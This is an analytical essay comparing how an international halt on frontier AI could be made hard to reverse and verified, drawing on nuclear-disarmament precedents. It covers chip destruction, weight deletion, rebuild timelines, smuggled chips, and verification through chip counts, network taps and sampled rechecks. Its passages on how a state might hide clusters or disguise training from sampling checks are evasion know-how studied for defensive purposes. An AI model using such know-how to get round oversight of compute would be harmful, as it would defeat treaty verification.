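*AI Breakout Time*, a forum post of September 2026, likens chips to enriched uranium because both come from a specialised supply chain that governments can watch. Centrifuges may be a closer match, because a chip can train one model after another, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium. A chip can also either run a chatbot or train its successor, much as a centrifuge can make either reactor fuel or weapons uranium.

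Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would oversee and certify the destruction of surplus and broken chips, and nobody could salvage the parts without permission. But the owner could still buy replacements as long as the factories were running, just as a state that burned its weapons uranium could make more if it kept its enrichment plant.

Operators could convert a cluster of chips so that it can run finished models (inference) but cannot easily train new ones. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so replacing the fast cables with slow ones would be enough. This resembles the conversion of American B-52 bombers to conventional weapons. A technician could reverse it by putting fast cables back, and cutting the cluster's power would be even easier to undo.

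AI chips have much shorter lives than plutonium or uranium. Scher and colleagues put the life of a chip at only a few years. A stock of chips would shrink if nobody replenished it, as a stock of tritium does. However, owners presumably retire many chips because better ones have come out, and the MIRI draft would ban research into better chips. Under a halt, old chips might therefore stay in use for much longer than they do now.

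Chip factories would probably be the hardest part of an AI programme to replace. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. According to *AI Breakout Time*, ASML makes about 60 of these machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and only Carl Zeiss in Germany can make the optics. Centrifuge parts, by contrast, generally have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier.

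Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned both the chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. Mayhew and colleagues estimated that a return would take five to ten years or more after the deepest nuclear step, destroying every enrichment and reprocessing plant. Both figures are judgements, but they suggest that closing chip factories could delay a return about as long as destroying those plants would.

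It would also meet the same objection, the loss to civilian industry, because smartphones depend on some of the same manufacturing processes as AI chips. Much of the loss would fall on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies supply both sides of the race. The supply chain may not stay this concentrated, since China already has one of its own that produces some notable AI chips.

### Buildings and power supply

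*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a MIRI researcher's talk about the treaty proposal, compares decommissioning a data centre with decommissioning weapons under the START treaties. The comparison works for inspection, since in both cases each side wants to check that the other has kept its promise, but it works less well for irreversibility, because a data centre without its chips can be replaced quickly.

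According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site would take 12 months. Military enrichment and reprocessing plants, by contrast, would take years to replace. Closing a data centre achieves very little if the owner moves its chips to another site.

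Electricity may be a bigger obstacle to rebuilding than the data centre itself. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 need about 70 megawatts before cooling. A site of that size needs transmission lines and substations, which satellites can see. Demolishing these along with the data centre would make rebuilding slower and easier to notice, whereas converting the site to another industry would leave the power supply in place. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of electricity, to make sure nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre.

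### Model weights

The nuclear comparison is weakest for a model's weights, which are a file that can be deleted quickly. If every copy is deleted, the developer must train the model again, which takes chips, data, money and the right staff. If somebody has kept one copy, undoing the deletion takes almost no effort.

A government can hand over a set of model weights and still keep a copy. Sealing the weights in a jointly guarded vault would have the same defect, because inspectors could not tell from the seal whether copies existed elsewhere. With nuclear material, inspectors can at least try to account for the whole stock, and material sent to a rival's reactors has left the country that gave it up. The closest nuclear counterpart to weights is the archive of weapon designs and simulation codes, which disarmament planners generally expect to survive.

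*AI Breakout Time* proposes destroying the weights of the strongest models, naming OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. This would set back their developers and rivals who rely on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The post accepts that deletion cannot push anyone further back than the best open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights. It puts open-weight models six to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

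That gap limits what deletion can achieve. The post's target is a breakout time of two to three years, and its guess is that AI able to improve itself without human help is one to two years away. Adding six to eight months gives 18 to 32 months at the present pace, so the world would also have to restrict chips to be sure of reaching the target. This total depends on one person's guess about self-improving AI.

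Scher and colleagues would allow existing models to stay in use. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded their proposed limit on training, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Their draft would ban only large amounts of further training on such models, because nobody can recall released weights.

Governments can stop a company from offering a model without making it delete anything. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* reports that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. The company could comply only by disabling them for every customer, and it noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had prompted the order. Suspension is a much smaller step than deletion, closer to taking a warhead off its missile than to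 dismantling the warhead.

### Know-how and the people who have it

The Australian article concludes that "knowledge, once spread, cannot be uninvented". Ford says much the same of nuclear weapons. But knowing how to build a nuclear weapon does not remove the need for several kilograms of plutonium or HEU, whereas better knowledge reduces the hardware an AI developer needs.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, which 16 H100s would take about two years to perform. If that rate held for five years, a training run at the limit could produce a model that would take 243 times as much computation to match today (3^5). A cut in chips would therefore limit capabilities much less over time, even if nobody rebuilt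 anything.

Some proposals would lower the limit on computation to compensate for better algorithms. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could do this. This works only while the limit stays high enough to enforce. *Is a Pause Enforceable*, which introduces a paper comparing eight proposals for enforcing AI treaties, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which enforcement fails.

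The MIRI draft goes further and restricts research. It would prohibit work that makes general-purpose training more efficient, and larger permitted training runs could use only approved techniques. Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The government had a head start because it had run the wartime laboratories. Most AI knowledge is held by private companies and universities, which have already published a great deal of it. The ban could stop people from adding to that knowledge, but it could not make published work secret again.

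The remaining candidate is the researchers' skills, some of which are tacit and might fade with disuse. Few people have these skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory who would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large budget. American warhead design depended on a similarly small group.

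The draft would have inspectors interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do frontier research. Its precedent is the Moscow science centre for former Soviet weapons scientists. Such civilian jobs help keep people from prohibited work, but they also keep them in practice. The draft encourages AI research in medicine, driving and other specific applications, which uses many of the same skills. A halt with such generous exceptions would not cause the loss of tacit knowledge that Ritchie hoped for in weapons work.

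Existing models also partly make up for lost staff. *AI Breakout Time* argues that current systems already help researchers build their successors faster. If so, a country that dismissed its researchers but kept its models would keep some of the researchers' skill. Nuclear simulation codes help in a similar way, but less.

### What the proposals would do with existing chips

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), also from MIRI, describes two general approaches, limiting access to large numbers of chips and monitoring what the chips do. The institute's draft treaty relies mainly on monitoring. Within 120 days, governments would register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and bring it into declared facilities under inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners would keep their property. The treaty's commentary also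 discusses stronger measures.

| Measure | What happens to the chips | What one country would have to do to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored consolidation | They run existing models under inspection | Expel the inspectors and start training |
| Slow connections | They can run models but not easily train them | Refit fast cables |
| Verified shutdown, if monitoring fails | They stay in place without power | Switch them on |
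| Storage in a third country | They operate where others could confiscate them | Seize them or find replacements |
| Shared licences or killswitches | They run only while other governments allow it | Defeat the lock or replace the chips |
| Certified destruction | Nobody can use them again | Buy or make new ones |
| Destruction and closure of the supply chain | No new ones appear either | Rebuild the industry, perhaps over a decade or more |

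The draft adopts the first three and uses certified destruction only in particular cases. Its commentary offers licences, killswitches and third-country storage as options for governments worried about withdrawal, and it rejects closing the supply chain.

Licences and killswitches have no real nuclear equivalent, because nobody can disable plutonium remotely. They could make a cut hard to reverse without destroying anything, but each government would be giving a rival the power to shut down equipment that its companies and perhaps its armed forces rely on. The technology is also immature. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop.

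Under the draft treaty, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond any withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier treaties, and they cite North Korea's departure from the NPT as a warning. A government willing to leave is unlikely to disable its own chips first unless it fears what others will do, so the draft allows other parties to respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

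### Custody or destruction?

Destroying the chips would give other governments more time to respond to a breakout. Scher and colleagues agree, but they doubt that the extra time is worth losing every useful thing the chips do. They also want countries to have a reason to join the treaty. Under their draft, only members could own large clusters, an incentive that a treaty could not offer if it destroyed the chips.

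The case for storing chips under monitoring rather than destroying them depends on strong verification and on governments being willing to act when inspectors find a violation. Destruction depends less on either. Scrapped chips, like the missiles scrapped under the INF Treaty, would stay scrapped after inspections ended, whereas chips in monitored storage are only as secure as the monitoring.

Custody has become harder to defend as models have improved. Scher and colleagues wrote that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking whether an old one is doing dangerous work. That mattered less in August 2025, when existing models did not seem clearly able to do much to advance superintelligence. A year later, *AI Breakout Time* judged that GPT-6 would greatly speed up AI research. If so, a monitored data centre running only permitted models could still help its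 owner towards a breakout, and inspectors would have to know what the models were working on.

Destruction also has a weakness, because governments can destroy only the chips they find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the United States and China destroyed their declared chips and one of them had hidden 100,000, that country would have a large advantage until the other could manufacture more. If both had kept monitored stocks instead, the other could restart at once, which is also the justification for keeping warheads in reserve.

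It might be better to destroy surplus chips, keep the rest under inspection and limit production. The MIRI draft lets its governing council cap annual output so that countries can replace old chips without building up a reserve. A cap matters because a pause becomes easier to break as the stock of chips grows. In an illustrative example from Gan's model, compute doubles every six months during a pause, and a country that begins six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months.

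### The case for a halt that can be undone

Most proposals for an AI halt include a restart, whereas supporters of nuclear disarmament do not plan to bring the weapons back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a long moratorium that humanity could lift once it had justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as strong controls against misuse and a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

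If a halt is meant to be temporary, anything that makes it harder to reverse also makes the restart more expensive. Governments would have to rebuild factories they had paid to close, and they would lose the benefits of AI in the meantime. Safety research also needs compute and capable models to study, so destroying both could delay meeting the conditions for lifting the halt. Countries would probably rebuild at different speeds, and the restart could become the race that the halt was supposed to prevent.

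Finke also argues that governments will prefer an agreement with a plausible way out, because their views of AI are likely to change faster than their views on most subjects. An agreement that binds them too tightly, he says, is more likely to provoke violations. He recommends a fixed period, with withdrawal possible in extraordinary circumstances. After the period ends, a new organisation would set the conditions for safe development, and the limit on computation could rise in stages.

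Finke proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawal, while the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues proposes twelve. Finke is concerned with members that need to stay ahead of an outsider building a data centre, whereas Scher and colleagues are concerned with a member that leaves in order to race. A short period protects members against the outsider but makes a member's withdrawal to race more dangerous.

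An easily reversed halt might also end too soon. Finke concedes that developers who expect a fixed term to expire could spend it preparing to expand, and that companies would lobby over the renewal. He also notes that some authors, including Aguirre, think humanity should never develop AI beyond certain levels. Anyone who accepts that has little reason to value reversibility and should prefer to close the factories.

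For everyone else, it matters who can reverse the halt. If restarting a store of chips required the consent of several governments, they could easily reopen it together, but one of them would find it hard to exploit alone. The draft treaty comes close to this, because its governing council, initially the United States and China, must agree before anyone relaxes the limits. But either country could refuse to end the halt, even after the other was satisfied that development was safe. The other country could wait, or it could withdraw and give up its chips.

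## How long would a reduction in AI capacity last, and could it be checked?

Once a government decided to break a halt in frontier AI, the halt would last only until that government had a large cluster running and had trained a model on it. Mayhew and colleagues estimated such times for nuclear plants, and published lead times for chips, buildings and electricity allow a rough estimate for AI. The example here is a data centre that draws about one gigawatt, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest data centre operating in November 2026 at about that size.

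### Rebuilding a one-gigawatt cluster

According to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, chip designers must decide what they need as much as 12 months before TSMC delivers it. Customers can pay a large premium for earlier delivery, but TSMC does not guarantee it.

Among the American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from breaking ground to reaching one gigawatt ranged from one year to 3.6 years. The shortest time was xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits first show work on the land, so these times exclude earlier planning.

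Electricity can take longer than either. According to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*, American developers wait four years on average to get power after asking a utility for it, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. Developers can build while they wait, but if a site reached a gigawatt in one year, its developer must have applied long before or got the power some other way.

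The table adds an assumed three months for the training run and up to five months for installing the chips. The five-month figure comes from Epoch AI's assumption that a data centre starts working 150 days after its roof is finished. It is probably too long for a hall that already has its cooling and cables.

| What the state gave up | What sets the pace | Time until it has trained a model |
|---|---|---|
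| Nothing; the chips are switched off on site | The training run | About 3 months |
| The chips, now in storage elsewhere | Reinstalling them, then the training run | Up to 8 months |
| The chips, destroyed; buildings and power remain | The chip order | 15 to 20 months |
| Chips and site, rebuilt at the fastest known pace | The chip order, with construction close behind | 15 to 20 months |
| Chips and site, with an average wait for grid power | Electricity | About 51 months |

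Demolishing the buildings adds no time in the fourth row, because a fast builder can put up new ones while waiting for the chips. Cutting the power connection adds more than two years, but only if the state has to queue for a new one like an ordinary developer. A government that had decided to break a treaty could take electricity from other users.

The rows with destroyed chips also assume that TSMC will fill the order. A country that depends on foreign factories would need consent from the governments of the countries where they are located, which it would be unlikely to get. Its order could take far longer than 12 months, or never arrive. A country with its own factories would not have this problem, though its chips might be worse.

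A treaty that covered only the biggest sites would miss most of the hardware. In late 2025 the 13 American data centres that Epoch AI tracked held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents (chips counted by their performance relative to Nvidia's H100), while customers worldwide had received about 15 million. A government that scrapped its largest clusters could commandeer chips from smaller ones, which would put it in the second row of the table instead of the third.

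### How fast a fixed cut weakens

Suppose that training today's best model takes 100,000 chips for three months, and that a treaty leaves a country with 5,000, one-twentieth of the requirement. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result to a third each year, the requirement falls to about 33,000 chips after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. The 5,000 chips become enough after about 2.7 years. The general rule is

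time until the cut is used up = ln(size of the cut) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

With threefold improvement a year, a twentyfold cut would last ln 20 ÷ ln 3, or 2.7 years. With sixfold improvement a year, it would last 1.7 years. The time depends heavily on the rate of improvement, which researchers have not established precisely.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until one-twentieth is enough |
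|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 4.3 to 1.7 years |
| Barnett | 3 to 60 times | 2.7 to 0.7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, middle estimate | 10 times | 1.3 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, full range | 2 to 400 times | 4.3 to 0.5 years |

The figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) come from a single 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the range across several estimates. Barnett works at MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty. The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) come from comparing individual models that reached similar capability with different amounts of compute. The researchers had few such models and consider the method "quite unreliable", so the figure of 400 is weak evidence. The lower figures are better supported but are based on older models.

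The sum leaves out several factors, some of which would make the cut last longer and others shorter. The most important may be that algorithms improve partly because compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could be explained by the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes help more as training runs get bigger, and training budgets were growing about fourfold a year. If so, a country limited to 5,000 chips might see much slower progress than threefold, and the cut would last longer. The evidence is partly an extrapolation, and it has little bearing on improvements that developers have already published, which a small cluster can still use if they work at small scale.

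However, a developer with too few chips can train for longer. At threefold annual progress, the country with 5,000 chips could wait 2.7 years and then train for three months, finishing after about three years. If it started after 18 months instead, a three-month run would require nearly four times as many chips as it had, so training would take about a year. It would finish after about two and a half years, six months sooner. It could also swap its chips for faster ones if the treaty limited the number of chips but not their performance.

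Governments might also misjudge how deep a cut they had made. If countries destroyed 95% of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, 750,000 would be left, enough for seven training runs of 100,000 chips at once. Leaving only 5,000, a twentieth of what one such run needs, would mean destroying 99.97%.

Scher and colleagues add that steady threefold progress would at least give governments plenty of warning that their limit was failing, whereas a sudden improvement in algorithms might give very little.

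### How much warning would that leave?

As in nuclear disarmament, other governments would need enough time to respond once they noticed an attempt to break the halt. If they noticed after a month, they would have about two months left if the chips had been switched off, up to seven if they had been put in storage, and 14 to 19 if they had been destroyed.

Mayhew and colleagues estimate that a nuclear-weapon state that had disposed of its weapons material and closed its military production plants would need about five years to replace the plants. Other governments could take a year to notice and still have four years to respond. The same delay would use up all the warning time in both AI cases where the chips survive, and would leave three to eight months where they had been destroyed. North Korea's neighbours had 45 months to respond and did not stop its first test. An AI agreement that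 left the chips intact would therefore need governments to agree on a response faster than they usually do. A switched-off cluster is more like a stock of intact pits beside a working pit plant than like a state that has given up its weapons material and production plants.

Governments could respond to an AI breakout by switching their own chips back on, which is quicker than most nuclear responses. Gan builds his model around this response. In the model, inspectors who took ten months to notice a secret advance would be in time at the start of the pause. A year into the pause they would be too late, because compute would have kept growing and the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up.

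Gan also asks how long both countries would go on paying for inspections. In his example, the agreement is worth keeping until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries would never sign. He chose the national payoffs for illustration, so the dates mean little, but they change a lot with the cost of monitoring. In his model, a chance of just 32% of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter it at the start, because a country that is caught loses a lot. But a government that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

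He assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. But in the same example, if the leader restarted on schedule, it would still reach the most advanced level of AI before a follower that had broken out and overtaken it. Most of these numbers depend on whether a few months' lead would be decisive, and nobody has good evidence about that.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the planners behind Plan A, proposes a way to make chips that survive the halt harder to use once it fails. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its site, so each would destroy its chips before withdrawing rather than let the other seize them. Both would then rely on smaller stocks agreed beforehand. The chips would therefore be destroyed only if the agreement broke down. He thinks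 breakdown is the larger danger, and puts the chance that the deal collapses or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to put its most valuable computers within its rival's reach, or trusting itself to blow them up during a crisis.

### Hidden chips

All these times apply only if the state has to rebuild something. A state with a working hidden cluster needs only the three-month training run, and inspectors might never see the run start.

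Large hidden stocks are plausible. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock and comparable to what xAI had at the time. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. The Chinese government may know about the smuggled chips and could declare them under a treaty, but other governments would have no sales records from which to work out how many to expect.

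The Plan A team's middle estimate is that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. That would be about 75,000 H100-equivalents of the late-2025 stock, not far below the 100,000 in the leading data centres of mid-2024. The team says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the estimates remain very uncertain.

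A cluster of 75,000 H100s would draw about 50 megawatts before cooling, a twentieth of the power of the sites that Epoch AI watches. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the size of its cooling equipment in satellite images, and warns that the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its estimate. That is accurate enough to spot a gigawatt site in open country, but a 50-megawatt cluster inside an industrial estate would be much harder to pick out, especially if the owner had put the chillers under a roof.

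### Counting and sealing chips

Chip inspectors could use many of the same methods as nuclear inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how they would read each chip's unique identifier, count the chips against the declaration, and check for tampering. They would also compare a data centre's electricity use with what its declared chips should need, since a gap might reveal undeclared chips. This approach needs no new technology, so governments could start immediately if they let inspectors in and allowed cameras to confirm that no chips were removed.

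*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows an IAEA practice called design information verification, in which inspectors check a plant against its plans. In a data centre, inspectors would look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. The paper also suggests using suppliers' records, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. This is similar to watching for purchases of centrifuge components.

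Inspectors could count new AI chips at the factory, which they could never do with Cold War plutonium. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Barnett expects tracking new production to be considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, so he wants governments to keep the industry concentrated. He also wants new chips to have to prove their location electronically before they will run. This check would be of little use to inspectors if owners could turn it off, even for a week.

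Inspectors must count chips more accurately as the stock grows. To rule out 100,000 hidden chips in a world stock of 15 million, they must account for 99.3% of it. If the stock grows tenfold, they must account for 99.93%. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with large stocks of plutonium, where a 1% error can be enough for an arsenal.

A cheat might avoid AI chips by training on ordinary computers, which nobody proposes to count. That looks unlikely for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest training run spread over many locations had reached about 0.1% of the size of a frontier run, and it used AI chips. The Plan A team estimates that a frontier run would need 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which a government could hardly use in secret. But companies keep publishing better ways to spread training across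 distant locations, and Barnett counts this among the trends that could make limits on training unenforceable.

### Letting inspectors into the laboratory

Managed access matters more for AI than for warheads in one respect, because an AI company does most of its work on computers that inspectors could watch. Choussat and Khoja propose Whole-Lab Inspection, in which Chinese and American inspectors would work inside AI companies in each other's countries. They would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, internal messages, work records, code and data on how the chips are being used. They would use monitoring systems that the companies already operate. Choussat and Khoja think this would be enough to verify a slowdown and that governments need not wait for more advanced tools.

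The drawback is that the inspectors would learn how to build the models. If inspectors saw too much, a warhead inspector could breach the NPT, and an AI inspector could take home better algorithms that would shorten the time a secret project in their own country needed. The planner who suggested building in Mongolia has put rough numbers on this trade-off.

| What outsiders may see | Share of AI progress that secret projects could use |
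|---|---|
| All training code and algorithms | 38% |
| Reports from auditors kept in isolation | 24% |
| An occasional yes-or-no signal | 7% |

These are guesses, and he prefers the first option because outside researchers could then judge whether the models were safe. Still, the guesses show why designers keep returning to the yes-or-no check, which gives away the least, although it also provides the least information about safety.

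Besides the difficulty with companies, Barnett expects governments to resist inspections of military data centres and classified research programmes. He cites the START treaties as evidence that two rivals can accept intrusive visits when they badly want an agreement. But START inspectors went to declared missile bases and factories whose purpose was already known.

### Yes-or-no checks on what chips compute

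Researchers are trying to build a data-centre equivalent of the British and Norwegian information barrier. It would confirm that chips are running permitted models and not training new ones, without exposing code or customers' data.

The most developed design is probably *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper that MIRI hosts. It has roughly four stages:

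1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic passing between chips, which gives evidence of every calculation, when it happened and on which hardware.
2. The operator commits to a record of what the chips did, so it cannot change the record later.
3. Trusted computers pick entries at random and repeat the calculations to see whether the results match.
4. Inspectors learn the outcome and not the underlying data, which contains business secrets.

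The same proposal rechecks only a random sample of the recorded work to limit the computing needed. If 1% of that work is disguised training and the trusted computers recheck 500 entries, the chance that they miss all of it is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If only 0.1% is disguised, the chance rises to about 61%. Sampling is therefore good at catching large violations, and repeated rounds would help catch small ones. Sampling cannot catch work that never enters the record, so the design also includes other defences, such as cutting the chips off from outside networks and wiping their memory.

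Taps on a data centre's connection to the outside world are closer to ready than taps on its internal connections. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, finds that tapping the external connection would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price, or under $4.4 million for a $44 billion site, Epoch AI's typical figure for a gigawatt of servers. Tapping the internal connections is much harder because chips exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world, and Cankaya expects operators to have to phase it in. But most of the traffic in a training run is internal, so the external tap would provide less information about it.

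Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which combines network taps with repeated calculations. Amodo is the engineering firm building the pilot, so this is the developer's own account of its progress. *Fides*, an anonymous software project with the same purpose, reports a less favourable assessment that Amodo published of the 17 pieces of engineering the approach requires. Four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track. Amodo was also unsure about memory wipes. This assessment is second-hand and may be out of date.

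*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post presenting the same design, gives a similar picture. It says progress is slow because there are too few people and no shared vision of what to build, and it predicts that critics will find flaws on paper before the system is ready to be attacked in a laboratory. Barnett likewise says that such tools must get past the prototype stage and withstand attacks by states. The British and Norwegian barrier was further along, and its partners had tried it on real plutonium, but they still called it a research tool.

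The method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) would collect evidence of what a cluster computed. Somebody else would have to decide which computations to allow and whether the declared ones complied, and undeclared chips are "fully outside" its scope. A nuclear inspector is similarly limited when a test can confirm that a container holds plutonium but not that it holds all of the country's plutonium. Physics fixes the difference between weapons material and other material, but the difference between running a model and training one depends on how programmers write the software, and a government could pay skilled programmers to blur it.

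Barnett and the MIRI draft both propose a verified shutdown as a last resort if inspectors do not trust the monitoring. A shutdown is simple to check and reveals nothing secret, but everyone loses the use of the chips.

### Are chips easier to track than warheads?

Reductions in AI capacity may be easier to check than warhead reductions, partly because there are few chip factories and large clusters have visible power and cooling equipment. A chip also has to run to be useful, while a warhead can sit in a vault for decades without any outward sign. Inspectors can handle a chip, read its number and photograph it without learning how to make one, so they would largely avoid the main problem in the UK–Norway exercises, which was confirming an object without seeing it.

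A reduction in AI chips would be harder to check than a reduction in warheads, because chips are far more numerous and have ordinary commercial uses. The nuclear-armed states have thousands of warheads, held by armed forces that track them carefully. The world has millions of AI chips, and most belong to companies that routinely buy, sell, rent and scrap them. Epoch AI's low and high estimates for smuggled chips alone differ by more than a million. A data centre full of chips is also not evidence of wrongdoing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that workable checks exist for some AI agreements, but that others would face severe political difficulty, particularly rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons.

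The largest difference from nuclear disarmament is that AI models can be copied. Barnett says that verifying the deletion of a model's weights is an unsolved problem. The weights of the biggest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during ordinary training, spread over many chips, so even an honest company would struggle to prove it had deleted them all. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. If it could do AI research by itself, a government that had kept a copy could make progress on a cluster too small for anyone to count.

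The chip count would therefore work best before such models exist. Even then, its tolerance for error would have to shrink, whereas the IAEA can keep its threshold of 8 kg of missing plutonium indefinitely. If progress is threefold each year, inspectors who could safely overlook 5,000 hidden chips this year could overlook only about 1,700 next year and fewer than 200 in three years.
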